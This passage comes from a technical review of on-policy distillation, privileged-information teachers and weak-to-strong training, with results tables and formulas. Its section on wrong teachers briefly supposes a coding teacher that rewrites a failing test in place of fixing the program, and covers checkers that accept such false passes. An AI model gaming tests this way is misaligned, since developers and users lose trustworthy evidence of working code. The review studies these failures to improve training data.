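| Gemma, online shopping | 38.0 | 40.5 | 44.3 | 48.1 |
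| Gemma, science experiments | 61.1 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 61.7 |

SPOD beat the best OPD checkpoint in all six settings. On science experiments the Gemma student only matched its teacher, since the 0.6-point difference is about one task in 180. Unlike ordinary OPD, SPOD also uses information about whether each run succeeded. Reinforcement learning uses it too, but with the Qwen student SPOD scored 5.5 points higher on average than reinforcement learning alone, in about a quarter of the GPU time. So the teacher still contributed something that the success signal couldn't.

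SPOD can't identify which actions made a run succeed. If a student made the needless broad replacement in the library repair, then undid it and passed the tests, SPOD would stop the teacher from discouraging the replacement, even if the teacher rightly disfavoured it.

### Solving tasks more often or solving more tasks

A student can outscore its teacher without learning to solve any new tasks. Suppose a teacher always solves 70 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 30, while a student solves each task on 30% of its attempts. If training raises that rate to 80%, the student outscores the teacher on single attempts, 80% to 70%. But even before training, the student could have solved nearly all 100 tasks with 48 attempts at each. OPD may improve an agent's single-attempt success much more than the range of tasks it can solve at all, or the reverse.

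*Solving Without Stopping* measured both for students that learned maths from Qwen3-8B. The table shows averages over three benchmarks. In thinking mode, the models reason at length before answering. The students in these rows first learned the format from short worked solutions. "At least once" means within 48 attempts on two of the benchmarks and 32 on the third.

| Student | Single attempt, before | Single attempt, after | At least once, before | At least once, after |
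|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, no thinking | 42.7% | 54.9% | 73.6% | 79.1% |
| 1.7 billion, no thinking | 29.4% | 44.0% | 64.6% | 72.5% |
| 0.6 billion, no thinking | 4.8% | 32.8% | 51.2% | 59.3% |
| 4 billion, thinking | 53.2% | 65.1% | 76.8% | 85.5% |
| 1.7 billion, thinking | 35.8% | 39.2% | 66.4% | 62.8% |
| 0.6 billion, thinking | 23.8% | 29.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |

No student here reached its teacher's average single-attempt score, which was 59.5% without thinking and 85.7% with thinking. The researchers also report a ceiling within each student, because in all 27 combinations of training route, size and benchmark, the trained student's single-attempt score stayed below the share of problems it could solve at least once in 48 attempts before training. That comparison alone isn't strong evidence of a ceiling, since solving a problem once in 48 attempts is much easier than solving it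 on a typical attempt.

Better evidence comes from the problems that a student never solved before training. These made up between 23% and 60% of the problems but supplied at most an eighth of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. In one exception, the 4-billion-parameter student in thinking mode went from solving 40% of AIME 2026 problems at least once to solving 70%.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sampled 256 responses per problem and found no problem that only the distilled student could solve. However, the test favoured this result, because the researchers drew extra responses from the original student whenever only the distilled student had succeeded, but did not do the same for the distilled student when only the original had succeeded. In *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026), the outcome depended on the benchmark. On one set of programming problems, on-policy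 distillation raised single-attempt accuracy from 64.6% to 69.5%, but success within 16 attempts fell from 73.5% to 72.9%. On LiveCodeBench, single-attempt accuracy rose from 17.5% to 26.8%, and success within 16 attempts rose from 50.4% to 54.2%.

Distillation can help even when it doesn't widen the range of problems a model can solve. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) compared a base model with a version trained with OPD. Both solved about 80% of problems at least once in 64 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the base model averaged 51.9 on the final benchmarks and the distilled model averaged 59.2.

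Zhong and colleagues didn't measure success over many attempts, so the student's overshoot doesn't show that its range grew. But some of their other results suggest that it did. Before training, the Qwen student failed all 143 ALFWorld tasks that involved cleaning, heating or cooling an object, in each of three evaluations. At its peak, it solved between 73% and 87% of each kind. Perhaps it had lacked only a few habits, such as going to the microwave first, whereas a hard maths problem may require an idea that the student doesn't have.

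### Skills and facts

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested directly what OPD adds. They represented each fact as a random table that gives an output digit for every pair of input digits. The tables follow no rule, so a model can answer only from memory. The skill was combining results from several tables. The student knew 20 tables and could do chained calculations, where each step uses the previous result, but not branching ones, where it has to keep one result while working out another.

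Two teachers started as copies of the student. One was then trained on five more tables, and the other was trained to do branching calculations. Averaged over four models, a student of the teacher trained on branching got 79.1% of branching calculations right, even with structures that neither teacher nor student had trained on. With an untrained copy of the student as the teacher, the figure was 0.7%. A student of the teacher trained on more tables got only 13.1% of single lookups in the new tables right, and 0.5% of chained lookups. Allowing 32 tries per question raised success on the single lookups to only 15.7%.

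Tang and Yang traced the difference to reverse KL, which weights each token by the student's own probability. For reverse KL the gradient is:

∂KL(p ‖ q)/∂z_v = p(v) [log(p(v)/q(v)) − KL(p ‖ q)]

Suppose the student gives the correct digit a probability of 0.001, the teacher gives it 0.99, and both spread the rest evenly over the other nine digits. Reverse KL raises the correct digit's score by about 0.011, while forward KL raises it by 0.989, roughly 86 times as much. With forward KL on the student's text, accuracy on the new tables rose from 11% to 54% for a Qwen model and from 33% to 94% for a Gemma model. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) also found that the direction of KL strongly affects accuracy and the range of a student's outputs.

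Tests outside the artificial setting gave a similar but weaker result. A student's score on questions about events in 2026 fell from 11.3% to 9.6% after reverse-KL training with a teacher that scored 84.6%. On competition maths problems, a student's score rose from 17.4% to 23.9% with a teacher that scored 43.8%, a gain of 13 problems out of 201.

Standard OPD is therefore a reasonable way to teach an agent like the one repairing the library to test after each change, but a poor way to teach it the new release's function names, which it could look up instead.

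These results also help explain why studies disagree about the range of solvable tasks. The students in the artificial setting already knew every fact they needed, and their teacher had exactly the skill they lacked. Li, Zuo and colleagues likewise found that OPD works when the teacher has learned something the student hasn't. Tang and Yang add that, according to the Qwen3 technical report, OPD raised success within 64 attempts on maths, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point didn't. How much the range grows probably depends on how many skills the teacher has that the student lacks but knows enough to use.

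### When no stronger teacher exists

The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use as a teacher. Ordinary OPD from a weaker model would pull the student towards that model's probabilities, including its mistakes. Two methods from 2026 instead use the difference between two versions of a weaker model to find the direction in which that model improved.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, call their method W2S-OPD. They take a small model before and after an improvement, such as reinforcement learning, and add the change in its raw token scores to the scores of the student's own starting model:

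q = softmax( z_start + α (z_improved − z_original) )

The result q serves as the teacher in OPD with reverse KL, and α sets the weight given to the change. Suppose the student's starting scores are 1 for a token that begins a check and 2 for one that begins an answer, so it checks with probability 0.27. Reinforcement learning raised the small model's score for checking by 1.5 and lowered its score for answering by 0.5. With α = 1, the student's target scores are 2.5 and 1.5, which give a 0.73 probability of checking. The student is not trained to match the small model's own probability of checking, which may be much lower.

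The student, Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode, averaged 17.0 on four maths competitions. Reinforcement learning had raised a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model from 14.9 to 48.8. Ordinary OPD from that model raised the student's score to 46.5, and W2S-OPD raised it to 51.8, above the small model's 48.8. On programming, the student reached 60.9 with W2S-OPD, slightly below the small model's 61.5.

The small model in this test was smaller than the student but scored far higher than the student did at the start. Yu and colleagues also tried weaker sources. They raised the student's maths score from 17.0 to 23.0 using the difference between untrained 4-billion- and 0.6-billion-parameter models, which scored 14.9 and 1.7. They raised it to 18.4 using one 4-billion-parameter model with a correct hint and then with a wrong one. Both methods raised the programming score by about one point. A weaker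 model can thus improve a stronger one, but so far by much less than a small specialist can.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also transfers the change that reinforcement learning made in a small model, and *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) tries to extend a teacher's improvement past the point where the teacher stopped. In both methods, as in W2S-OPD, the small model or teacher still determines the student's training target.

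On-Policy Reverse Distillation (OPRD), from Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, leaves the aim to a program that checks answers. The student attempts problems, and reinforcement learning turns the results into a gradient g, the change in token scores that should raise its reward. OPRD then computes how reinforcement learning changed a smaller model's scores at the same point and scales that change to length 1, which gives a direction d. The student's update becomes:

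g′ = g + λ (d · g) d

This strengthens the part of g that lies along d and leaves the rest unchanged. With λ = 0.5 and d = (1, 0), an update of (2, 1) becomes (3, 1), and an update of (−2, 1) becomes (−3, 1). In the second case, the results pushed the student away from the smaller model's change, and OPRD made it move away faster. If g is zero, so is g′, so the smaller model never adds a separate goal.

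These are the scores from four kinds of task. Each trained student's score is an average over five checkpoints, so it reflects how fast the student learned as well as its final score.

| | Maths | Logic and puzzles | Programming | Visual tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller teacher | 38.7 | 44.7 | 38.2 | 67.7 |
| Student before training | 26.0 | 5.0 | 27.7 | 54.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 39.4 | 41.8 | 35.8 | 64.4 |
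| OPD | 39.4 | 42.8 | 38.5 | 65.6 |
| OPRD | 51.9 | 55.2 | 40.1 | 67.5 |

On multi-turn visual tool use, the student's average was just below its teacher's, but its final checkpoint beat the teacher on all four kinds of task. In one logic test, a teacher that scored 29% helped a student reach about 88%. Park and colleagues also compared OPRD with W2S-OPD on three tasks, and OPRD averaged 60.8 to W2S-OPD's 49.2. W2S-OPD doesn't use the checker's results during the student's training, which probably explains part of the gap.

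OPRD has nothing to strengthen when all of the student's attempts get the same reward. In one test, most of a small student's answers were invalid, and OPRD stayed below 20% while OPD reached 40.5%. OPRD can also amplify a side effect of the teacher's training. On one puzzle, the smaller model had learned to write much shorter answers, and the student copied the shortening and got stuck at 52.5%. When Park and colleagues measured the change from a later checkpoint, after most of the shortening had happened, the student reached 89.5%.

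Park and colleagues note that earlier models already helped supervise the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the student models in their own experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and in every comparison in the table the smaller teacher began well ahead of the student. A frontier developer could give a small teacher the same head start by training it as a specialist first, which costs less than running all the reinforcement learning on the large model. The experiments don't show how much OPRD would help a model that is already better than all its teachers.

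## What if the teacher knows something the student cannot see?

Developers can give a teacher information that the student won't have when it is used, such as the correct answer, the location of a hidden object or the file that contains a bug. This privileged information makes the teacher more accurate, but even a teacher that is always right can leave a student worse off than if it had learned nothing. Anyone who treats the teacher as an upper-bound oracle would therefore be wrong to assume that a more accurate teacher always produces a better student.

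### The poisoned doors

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, illustrate this with a game. An agent faces N doors, where N is at least 3. Door 1 has a lock with a fixed code. The right code earns a reward of 1 and a wrong code earns 0, so an agent can learn the code by trial and error. The other doors have no lock. In each round, one of them, chosen at random, hides a reward of 2, and the rest hide −2.

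An agent that can't tell which door hides the 2 should learn the code and use it every time, for a reward of 1. The teacher does know, so it opens the good door at once and always earns 2. The student sees the teacher open door 7 in one round and door 3 in the next, and nothing in its own input explains the difference. It learns to open one of the N − 1 unlocked doors at random, which gives an expected reward of:

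[2 − 2(N − 2)] / (N − 1) = −2(N − 3)/(N − 1)

With ten doors, this is −14/9, or about −1.56. An agent that typed random codes at door 1 would never score below 0. Filtering the teacher's runs by outcome does not help, because they all earn the maximum reward.

Reinforcement learning may not correct the student's behavior afterwards. The student would have to unlearn its habit of opening unlocked doors and then guess the code, because the teacher's runs never contain it. A random guess at a six-digit code would be right one time in a million.

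### Why more training doesn't help

Weihs and colleagues prove a general result. Let s be the full situation, including what only the teacher sees, and let o be the part the student sees. If the student is able to represent any policy based on o, the one that minimises the imitation loss is:

π_student(a | o) = E[ π_teacher(a | s) | o ]

The student's probability for each action is the teacher's probability averaged over all the situations that look the same to the student. Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's the imitation gap.

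This average includes only actions the teacher takes, and a teacher that already has the information never looks for it. In another of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end and can see only one cell in each direction. Suppose there are ten cells on each side. A sensible agent walks to one end and turns round if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it. A student that copies the teacher steps left or right with equal probability until it sees an end, and takes 91 steps on average.

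Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, derive how much of the loss is permanent. Let r be the privileged information and h what the student sees. The teacher's probabilities are q(· | h, r), the student's are p(· | h), and q̄(· | h) is the teacher's average over r. Writing log(q/p) as log(q/q̄) + log(q̄/p) and averaging gives:

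E_r[ KL(q ‖ p) ] = E_r[ KL(q ‖ q̄) ] + KL(q̄ ‖ p)

Training can reduce the second term to zero by making the student match the average. The first term doesn't contain p, so training can't change it. It equals the conditional mutual information between the teacher's action and r, which measures how much the action reveals about r beyond what the student can see. With ten doors, the teacher's choice reveals which of nine doors is good, so the loss can't fall below ln 9, or about 2.2.

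The worse policy even has the lower loss. A student that goes for the code 99.9% of the time and spreads the rest over the unlocked doors has a loss of ln 9000, or about 9.1. A developer who compared only the losses would pick the student that opens doors at random.

These results are for forward KL. Reverse KL, the usual choice in on-policy distillation (OPD), averages the teacher's log-probabilities, which favours actions that the teacher never quite rules out. Suppose the teacher gives the good door a probability of 0.98 and the locked door 0.01, and the other eight doors share the remaining 0.01. The best student chooses the locked door 1% of the time under forward KL and about 30% of the time under reverse KL. This is better, but the student still opens unlocked doors in most rounds.

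Privileged information is harmless when the student can recover whatever the teacher's choice depends on. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) states that the gap is zero if, once we know what the student sees, the rest of what the teacher sees doesn't help predict the teacher's action. The self-driving system *Learning by Cheating* comes close to meeting this condition, because its teacher received the exact layout of the road scene and its student could work out that layout from a camera image.

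Maths problems are a less clear case. As Hossain and colleagues acknowledge, a strong enough student could derive the answer from the problem. A student who can't do this lacks ability rather than information, so the gap with the teacher should shrink as students improve.

### Advice that doesn't give away the secret

Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, try to use privileged information without creating a large gap. Their method, LEAP, has OpenAI's GPT-4o correct a Llama model:

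1. The student trains on demonstrations and then attempts the tasks.
2. GPT-4o reads the failed runs with the privileged information in view.
3. It writes better reasoning and actions for the student's steps, under instructions not to reveal what it was told.
4. The student trains on the corrections, and the cycle repeats.

In one ALFWorld household task, the student keeps searching drawers for a phone. GPT-4o has the phone's location, a particular desk, but its correction gives only the general advice to check desks first because phones are often there. The student can use this advice in a house it has never seen.

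Choudhury and Sodhi prove a bound, similar to DAgger's, that the student's average reward per step is at least the informed teacher's minus a penalty. The penalty is the most reward that one wrong action can lose, multiplied by the sum of two errors. One is the error left over from training. The other, the realizability gap, is how far the informed teacher's action probabilities are from those of the best policy that lacks the privileged information.

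LEAP's ideal teacher acts as much like the informed teacher as it can while keeping its KL divergence from an uninformed teacher within a limit δ. This keeps the realizability gap to at most √(2δ). A tight limit makes the advice easier for the student to follow but leaves some of the teacher's knowledge unused. Enforcing the limit requires probabilities that GPT-4o doesn't expose, so LEAP relies on instructions in the prompt, and the proof doesn't guarantee that these keep the teacher within the limit.

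An experiment on ALFWorld shows how much the teacher's instructions matter. Choudhury and Sodhi wrote five prompts, each telling GPT-4o to use more of the privileged information than the last, and trained a student for one round with each. The student succeeded on 73.1% of tasks with the first prompt and 91% with the third. With the fifth it succeeded on 5.2%, far below the 65.7% it had scored before any corrections.

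The next table shows the main results. The GPT-4o scores are from runs without privileged information, which the student also lacks. Scores are success rates for ALFWorld and for InterCode, a set of Bash tasks. For WebShop, an online shopping simulator, they measure how well the purchase matches the request.

| Benchmark | Student | After demonstrations | Best round of corrections | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
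| ALFWorld | 8 billion | 65.7 | 91.8 | 65.7 |
| WebShop | 8 billion | 29.4 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
| InterCode | 8 billion | 41.4 | 49.9 | 71.3 |
| InterCode | 70 billion | 60.3 | 71.8 | 71.3 |

The 8-billion-parameter model clearly beat GPT-4o on ALFWorld, narrowly beat it on WebShop and scored far below it on InterCode, where even the 70-billion-parameter model only matched it. The method probably suits ALFWorld because much of the task is searching. GPT-4o also looks in likely places, but its guesses are based on internet text, whereas the student's corrections reflect where things actually are in ALFWorld.

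On ALFWorld, the privileged information mattered more than the strength of the teacher. When the 8-billion-parameter model corrected its own runs with access to that information, it also reached 91.8% after two rounds. Choudhury and Sodhi warn that other tasks may need a strong teacher to turn the information into good advice.

### Models that teach themselves with the answer in view

On-policy self-distillation applies the same idea to OPD. The teacher is a copy of the student that also sees the reference solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews the method for maths. In the paper that introduced it, the method matched or beat reinforcement learning using one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, compared with eight attempts of up to 16,000 for reinforcement learning. At an equal budget, though, each training step took about twice as long.

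The method can work well. In *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way and tested it on seven benchmarks in maths, programming, science and medicine. Its average score rose from 58.2 to 67.9, compared with 62.4 after ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions. But Robert and Qader cite experiments by Kaur and colleagues in which the method helped instruction-tuned models but reduced accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms in models trained to reason at length.

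Hossain and colleagues tested when the teacher benefits from seeing the reference solution. They cut off solutions by Qwen3-1.7B partway through and let the model continue with or without the reference. When the original attempt had failed, the model reached a correct answer 77% of the time with the reference and 37% without it. When the original attempt had succeeded, it did so 99% of the time with the reference and 95% without it. The teacher therefore relies on the reference mostly in failed attempts, where the student is least likely to be able to reproduce what the teacher does. In training, 72% of the student's attempts never reached a correct answer.

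This reliance can show up in the student's text. One of Zhang's trained models cited a "reference solution" that was not in its input. Zhang counts this as leaked hindsight, along with subtler shortcuts such as working toward the final answer before deriving it. The last checkpoint produced 23 shortcuts even though training had raised the model's scores, so benchmark scores can improve while the leak gets worse.

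A teacher that has seen the answer is also less likely to express doubt. Since teacher and student start as the same model, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, log q(y | h, r) − log p(y | h), measures how much seeing the solution changes the probability of token y. If the student writes "wait" with probability 0.10 and the teacher with probability 0.01, the difference is −2.3, and training makes the student less likely to write the word. According to Robert and Qader, this is how students lose the habit of pausing to check their work or try another route. The student stops expressing doubt without having learned the answer that made doubt unnecessary for the teacher.

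Single-attempt accuracy can hide the damage. In a study by Nicolicioiu and colleagues that Robert and Qader cite, self-distillation raised the single-attempt accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model's token probabilities were nonetheless more spread out than those of a model trained with reinforcement learning. That fits the averaging result, since an average over several confident teachers is less concentrated than any one of them. A student's answers can therefore express more confidence even as its choice of each token becomes more random.

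### Choosing what the teacher sees

The simplest remedy is to change what information the teacher gets. Robert and Qader cite a comparison of five kinds of information, with a strong model teaching a weaker one. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, the student scored 63.0 when the teacher had no privileged information, 59.5 when it had the final answer and 71.3 when it had step-by-step hints. For programming, the teacher can see the error message from the student's failed code. This suits agents, because an agent can get the same message by running the code itself. On LiveCodeBench, that method scored 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for reinforcement learning.

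Zhang limits how far the student follows the fully informed teacher. A second teacher sees only the first half of the solution, and the target is:

log q = log q_half + λ(log q_full − log q_half) − C

C makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the half-informed teacher would state the answer now with probability 0.10 and the fully informed one with probability 0.80, then λ = 0.6 gives a target of 0.49. Shortcuts at the last checkpoint fell from 23 to 18, and the average score rose from 67.9 to 70.3. The gain in maths may be overstated, because the reported scores on the two maths benchmarks match the best results from a test of five values of λ, and no single value produced both.

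Hossain and colleagues instead choose which attempts to train on. Their method, OASIS, samples eight attempts per problem and has the teacher score the shortest correct one. In place of the reference solution, the teacher is given another of the student's attempts, usually a failed one. OASIS raised average scores on three maths competitions by 3.6, 3.8 and 3.2 points for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Standard self-distillation raised them by 3.1, 2.0 and 0.1 points.

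That decline is partly due to short training. In a longer run with four times as many problems, standard self-distillation gained 3.7 points with the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.2 with the largest model, and OASIS's lead narrowed to 0.1 and 1.0 points respectively. Other evidence counts against training only on successes. Robert and Qader cite work by Armandpour and colleagues, which found that distillation helps mainly on failed attempts and that the teacher adds little but noise on successful ones. Both findings may hold if a teacher's corrections to failed attempts help most when the student can follow them and do the most harm when it can't.

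### Training the teacher for its student

When the developer controls the teacher's training as well, the teacher can learn behaviour that its student is able to copy. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, reduce the teacher's reward wherever the student can't match its actions:

reward = task reward − KL(π_teacher ‖ π_student)

They also adjust the teacher's parameters directly to bring its actions closer to the student's. In one test, a safe path leads through lava, and only the teacher can tell the path from the lava. An ordinary teacher takes the path, and its student walks into the lava. The student-aware teacher takes a longer route around the lava, which its student copies.

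In a harder test, a simulated drone had to avoid pillars. The teacher knew where the pillars were, while the student had a camera that faced one way. Every teacher succeeded more than 98% of the time, but students trained by plain imitation succeeded only 5% of the time, and those trained with DAgger 8%. The student-aware teacher learned to point the camera in the direction of flight, and its student reached 46%. Sharing network layers between teacher and student, without making the teacher student-aware, already gave 38%, so most of the improvement came from the shared layers.

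Mammadov and colleagues restrict the teacher's information. Their method, RAIL, trains one network to encode the teacher's observations and another to encode the student's, so that both produce nearly the same list of numbers for the same situation. A single policy learns to act on these numbers. The policy's rewards don't change the encoders, because that would let the privileged information back in. In the Corners task, only the teacher knows which corner of a grid holds the target. A separate network used to predict the target from the teacher's encoding was right 25.4% of the time, about as often as guessing among four corners.

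Weihs and colleagues leave the teacher alone and mix imitation with reward. In their method, ADVISOR, an extra output of the student's network does nothing but imitate the teacher. The main policy then trains on:

L = w · L_imitation + (1 − w) · L_reward, with w = exp(−α · KL(π_teacher ‖ π_extra))

Here α sets how quickly w, the weight on imitation, falls as the extra output gets further from the teacher. When the extra output can match the teacher, w is close to 1 and the student imitates; otherwise it learns mostly from rewards. With ten doors and α = 2, w is 1/81 for the choice of door. In the doors experiment, the reward was −0.59 with imitation, 0 with reinforcement learning and the full 1 with ADVISOR. Reinforcement learning alone never found the code, so the ADVISOR student presumably learned it by imitating the teacher, which could still supply the code once the student had chosen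 the locked door.

Mammadov and colleagues compared several of these approaches, though not ADVISOR. The table gives the students' success rates on TunnelVision, a maze in which the student sees only the cells in front of it, and CollectHealth, a 3D navigation task.

| Training | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
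| Reward plus imitation (COSIL) | 28% | 0% | 8% |
| Student-aware teacher | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |

On the first two tasks, every method except RAIL did worse than having no teacher. When the students received the same information as the teacher, all these methods matched or approached the teacher's performance, which is strong evidence that the missing information caused the failures. DAgger fixed much of the problem on CollectHealth but little on the other two tasks, because asking an informed teacher about more situations doesn't make its answers easier to reproduce. COSIL's poor results show that adding a reward isn't enough if the student must still stay close to the teacher's behavior even where it can't copy that behavior.

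These tasks were small simulations, and both RAIL and student-aware training require changing the teacher's parameters, so the teacher can't be a closed model. Deciding where to imitate the teacher is easier to apply to language models. Robert and Qader describe DemoPSD, a form of self-distillation that follows the teacher only where its token probabilities are close to the student's. But a large disagreement might also be a correction that the student could learn from. ADVISOR is better at separating such corrections from choices the student can't learn, because its extra output has already been trained to imitate the teacher.

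## What happens when the teacher is wrong?

A teacher without privileged information still makes mistakes, and some of them reach the student. In the library repair, the teacher might rewrite a failing test instead of fixing the program, and a checker that only runs the tests would keep the run. The teacher might also fix the program properly but make a needlessly broad edit along the way. When it scores the student's own attempt in on-policy distillation (OPD), it might give a high probability to a bad command. These mistakes need different remedies because a false pass is the checker's error, a bad step can occur in a run that the checker rightly accepts, and OPD usually involves no checker.

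### Failed runs that pass

Let p be the share of attempts in which the teacher really succeeds, and f the share of its failures that the checker wrongly accepts. If the checker also accepts every real success, the share of false passes among the kept runs is:

(1 − p)f / [p + (1 − p)f]

Suppose a checker keeps every successful run but also lets through 10% of failed ones, and the teacher makes 1,000 attempts. If the teacher succeeds 60% of the time, the checker keeps 600 successes and 40 of the 400 failures, so about 6% of the kept runs are failures. If it succeeds 10% of the time, the checker keeps 100 successes and 90 of the 900 failures, so about 47% are failures. On tasks the teacher can't solve at all, every kept run is a failure. The share of failures is therefore highest on the hardest tasks, even though the checker is equally strict on every task.

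This creates a problem for developers who keep one passing run per task to stop easy tasks from dominating the data. Take again the 300 tasks of which the teacher solves 100 on 80% of attempts, 100 on 10% of attempts and 100 never. With a checker that accepts 10% of failures, the expected training set looks like this:

| Sampling | Runs kept | False passes | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 111 | 21 | 19% |
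| Four attempts, keep every pass | 444 | 84 | 19% |
| Four attempts, keep one pass per task | 191 | 64 | 33% |
| Sixteen attempts, keep one pass per task | 278 | 130 | 47% |

The calculation treats false acceptances as independent, but they probably cluster on particular tasks, because a test suite that misses a case will accept the same wrong patch every time.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) gives direct evidence of false passes in SWE-Gym, a set of real software issues used to train agents. In its audit, models from two families judged patches that had passed the tests, without seeing the tests or the developer's fix. Two of the researchers then checked 15 patches that the audit counted as false passes. One judged 10 to be wrong and the other 12, so the audit found real errors but also flagged some correct patches.

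*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) reports a related problem in the same task set. 7.6% of one strong teacher's passing runs and 9.3% of another's used all 100 turns without finishing normally and passed the tests by accident. The patches may be correct, but a student that copies these runs doesn't learn when to stop.

The tests that agents run during a repair are weak evidence too. According to *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026), 46.0% of the passing checks that agents produced carried no information about the reported bug. In the library repair, such a check might test a function that the new release hadn't changed. Most runs also contained at least one informative check, but the agent couldn't tell from the output which checks were informative. Other checks were too narrow. Of those that failed on the original program and passed on the agent's patch, 26.9% also failed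 on the developer's own fix. A filter built from such checks would therefore accept some wrong patches and reject some correct ones.

### Bad steps in good runs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives every teacher token in a kept run the same weight, so the student copies the bad steps along with the good ones. That is why Lauffer and colleagues' student got worse when it was trained on runs that passed but contained loops.

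One remedy is to remove individual steps from the loss. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, had Claude Sonnet 4 label the steps in software repair runs as good, unnecessary or harmful. The loss for a run is then:

L = −Σₜ wₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is the teacher's whole response at step t, and wₜ is 0 for a harmful step and 1 for any other. The harmful step stays in the history, so in the library repair, the student would see the broad replacement and learn to undo it, but wouldn't learn to make it.

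Slinko and colleagues applied the labels to failed runs, which developers usually throw away. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 passing and 5,000 failed runs and tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Passing and failed runs, every step | 28.5% |
| Passing runs only | 30.9% |
| Passing and failed runs, harmful steps masked in the failed ones | 32.2% |
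| Passing and failed runs, harmful steps masked in both | 29.4% |

The 1.3-point gain over passing runs alone is small. Its confidence interval excludes zero, but two models trained with different random seeds can differ by almost as much (1.1 points). The failed runs are more clearly useful on their own, raising the student to 28.5%, averaged over three training runs. This fits the Terminal-Lego finding that failed runs, in which an agent can still do most things right, were useful.

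The last row shows why masking steps freely is risky. When Slinko and colleagues compared the critic with their own labels on 20 runs, it had found only 28% of the harmful steps, and only 60% of the steps it flagged were harmful. A larger share of its flags may be wrong in passing runs, which have fewer harmful steps. The critic is also instructed to compare each step with the shortest correct path. Undoing a mistake isn't on that path, so the critic might mask the recovery that the student should learn.

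### Using the correct fix to judge the steps

Real software issues come with a developer's fix, which an outcome filter ignores. P2T, the method in *From Patches to Trajectories*, uses that fix to judge the steps that lead to a patch. One model lists the facts and intermediate results needed to write the fix, and another removes any that couldn't be found without seeing it. For the library repair, the list might include the failing test, the function that the new release removed, the places that call it, and the wrapper. Each item depends on earlier ones.

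The teacher, which doesn't see the fix, writes several possible continuations of ten steps. P2T may rewrite one step in a continuation to steer it towards an item that is now within reach. Each step then gets a score:

score = (items newly established) / (items within reach), or 0 if any new item was out of reach

If four items are within reach, a step that establishes one of them scores 0.25. A step that adds the wrapper before the agent finds out why the tests fail scores 0. A separate check rejects a rewritten step that mentions a file or makes a claim for which the run has no evidence yet. P2T picks the shortest continuation that makes enough progress, keeps the first half of it and repeats the process. The finished run must still pass the tests.

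These are the results on SWE-bench Verified for a 32-billion-parameter student, with Qwen3-Coder-480B as the teacher:

| Training data | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Passing runs | 39.6% | $0.92 |
| Passing runs, with steps that caused tool errors masked | 40.6% | $0.95 |
| P2T, same number of runs | 42.4% | $0.85 |
| P2T, all runs | 50.4% | $0.78 |

With the same number of runs, P2T leads by only 2.8 points, and by 0.8 with GLM-5 as the teacher. Most of the full gain comes from tasks that the teacher couldn't solve without help. The Qwen teacher never produced a passing patch for 70.2% of the tasks, so an outcome filter would have left them out. Using the same compute for extra unaided attempts didn't close the gap.

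The quality of the steps still matters on these tasks. Removing the check for unsupported steps lowered the student's score from 50.4% to 43.2%, another example of the danger of privileged information.

### Teaching with the mistakes left in

TrajFusion, a method from Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, trains the student on wrong attempts directly. The teacher attempts each maths problem 16 times. A training example then strings together one or more wrong solutions, a short comment after each that something went wrong, and finally a correct solution. The number of wrong solutions is:

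k = min(k_max, ⌊α r u⌋)

Here r is the share of attempts that failed, u is the number of different wrong answers, and α and k_max are settings. If 8 of the 16 attempts fail with four different answers, r is 0.5 and u is 4, so with α = 1 the example includes two wrong solutions. If every attempt succeeds, the example contains only a correct solution.

With 15,000 training problems, a LLaMA3-8B student trained with TrajFusion, which includes wrong solutions as well as correct ones, averaged 34.0% on six maths benchmarks, against 27.9% when trained on the correct solutions alone. With 100,000 problems, the gain was about 3 points. TrajFusion also gives the student more text per problem, which could account for some of the gain. But the content of the mistakes matters too. With the same number of wrong solutions per example, the student scored 43.2% on MATH when those solutions had different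 answers and 40.7% when they repeated the most common wrong answer.

It is unclear whether this would work for agents. A wrong maths solution is only text, so the next attempt can start afresh, but a wrong action in the library repair changes the program. A successful run can therefore be added after a failed one only if the agent first restores the files. The method also leaves out problems that the teacher never solves.

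### When the teacher rewards bad text

In OPD, a teacher can mislead the student by scoring text that it would never write itself. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* examines a case in which Qwen3-4B taught the base version of Qwen3-1.7B to solve competition maths problems:

| | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Cut off at the length limit | Severe repetition |
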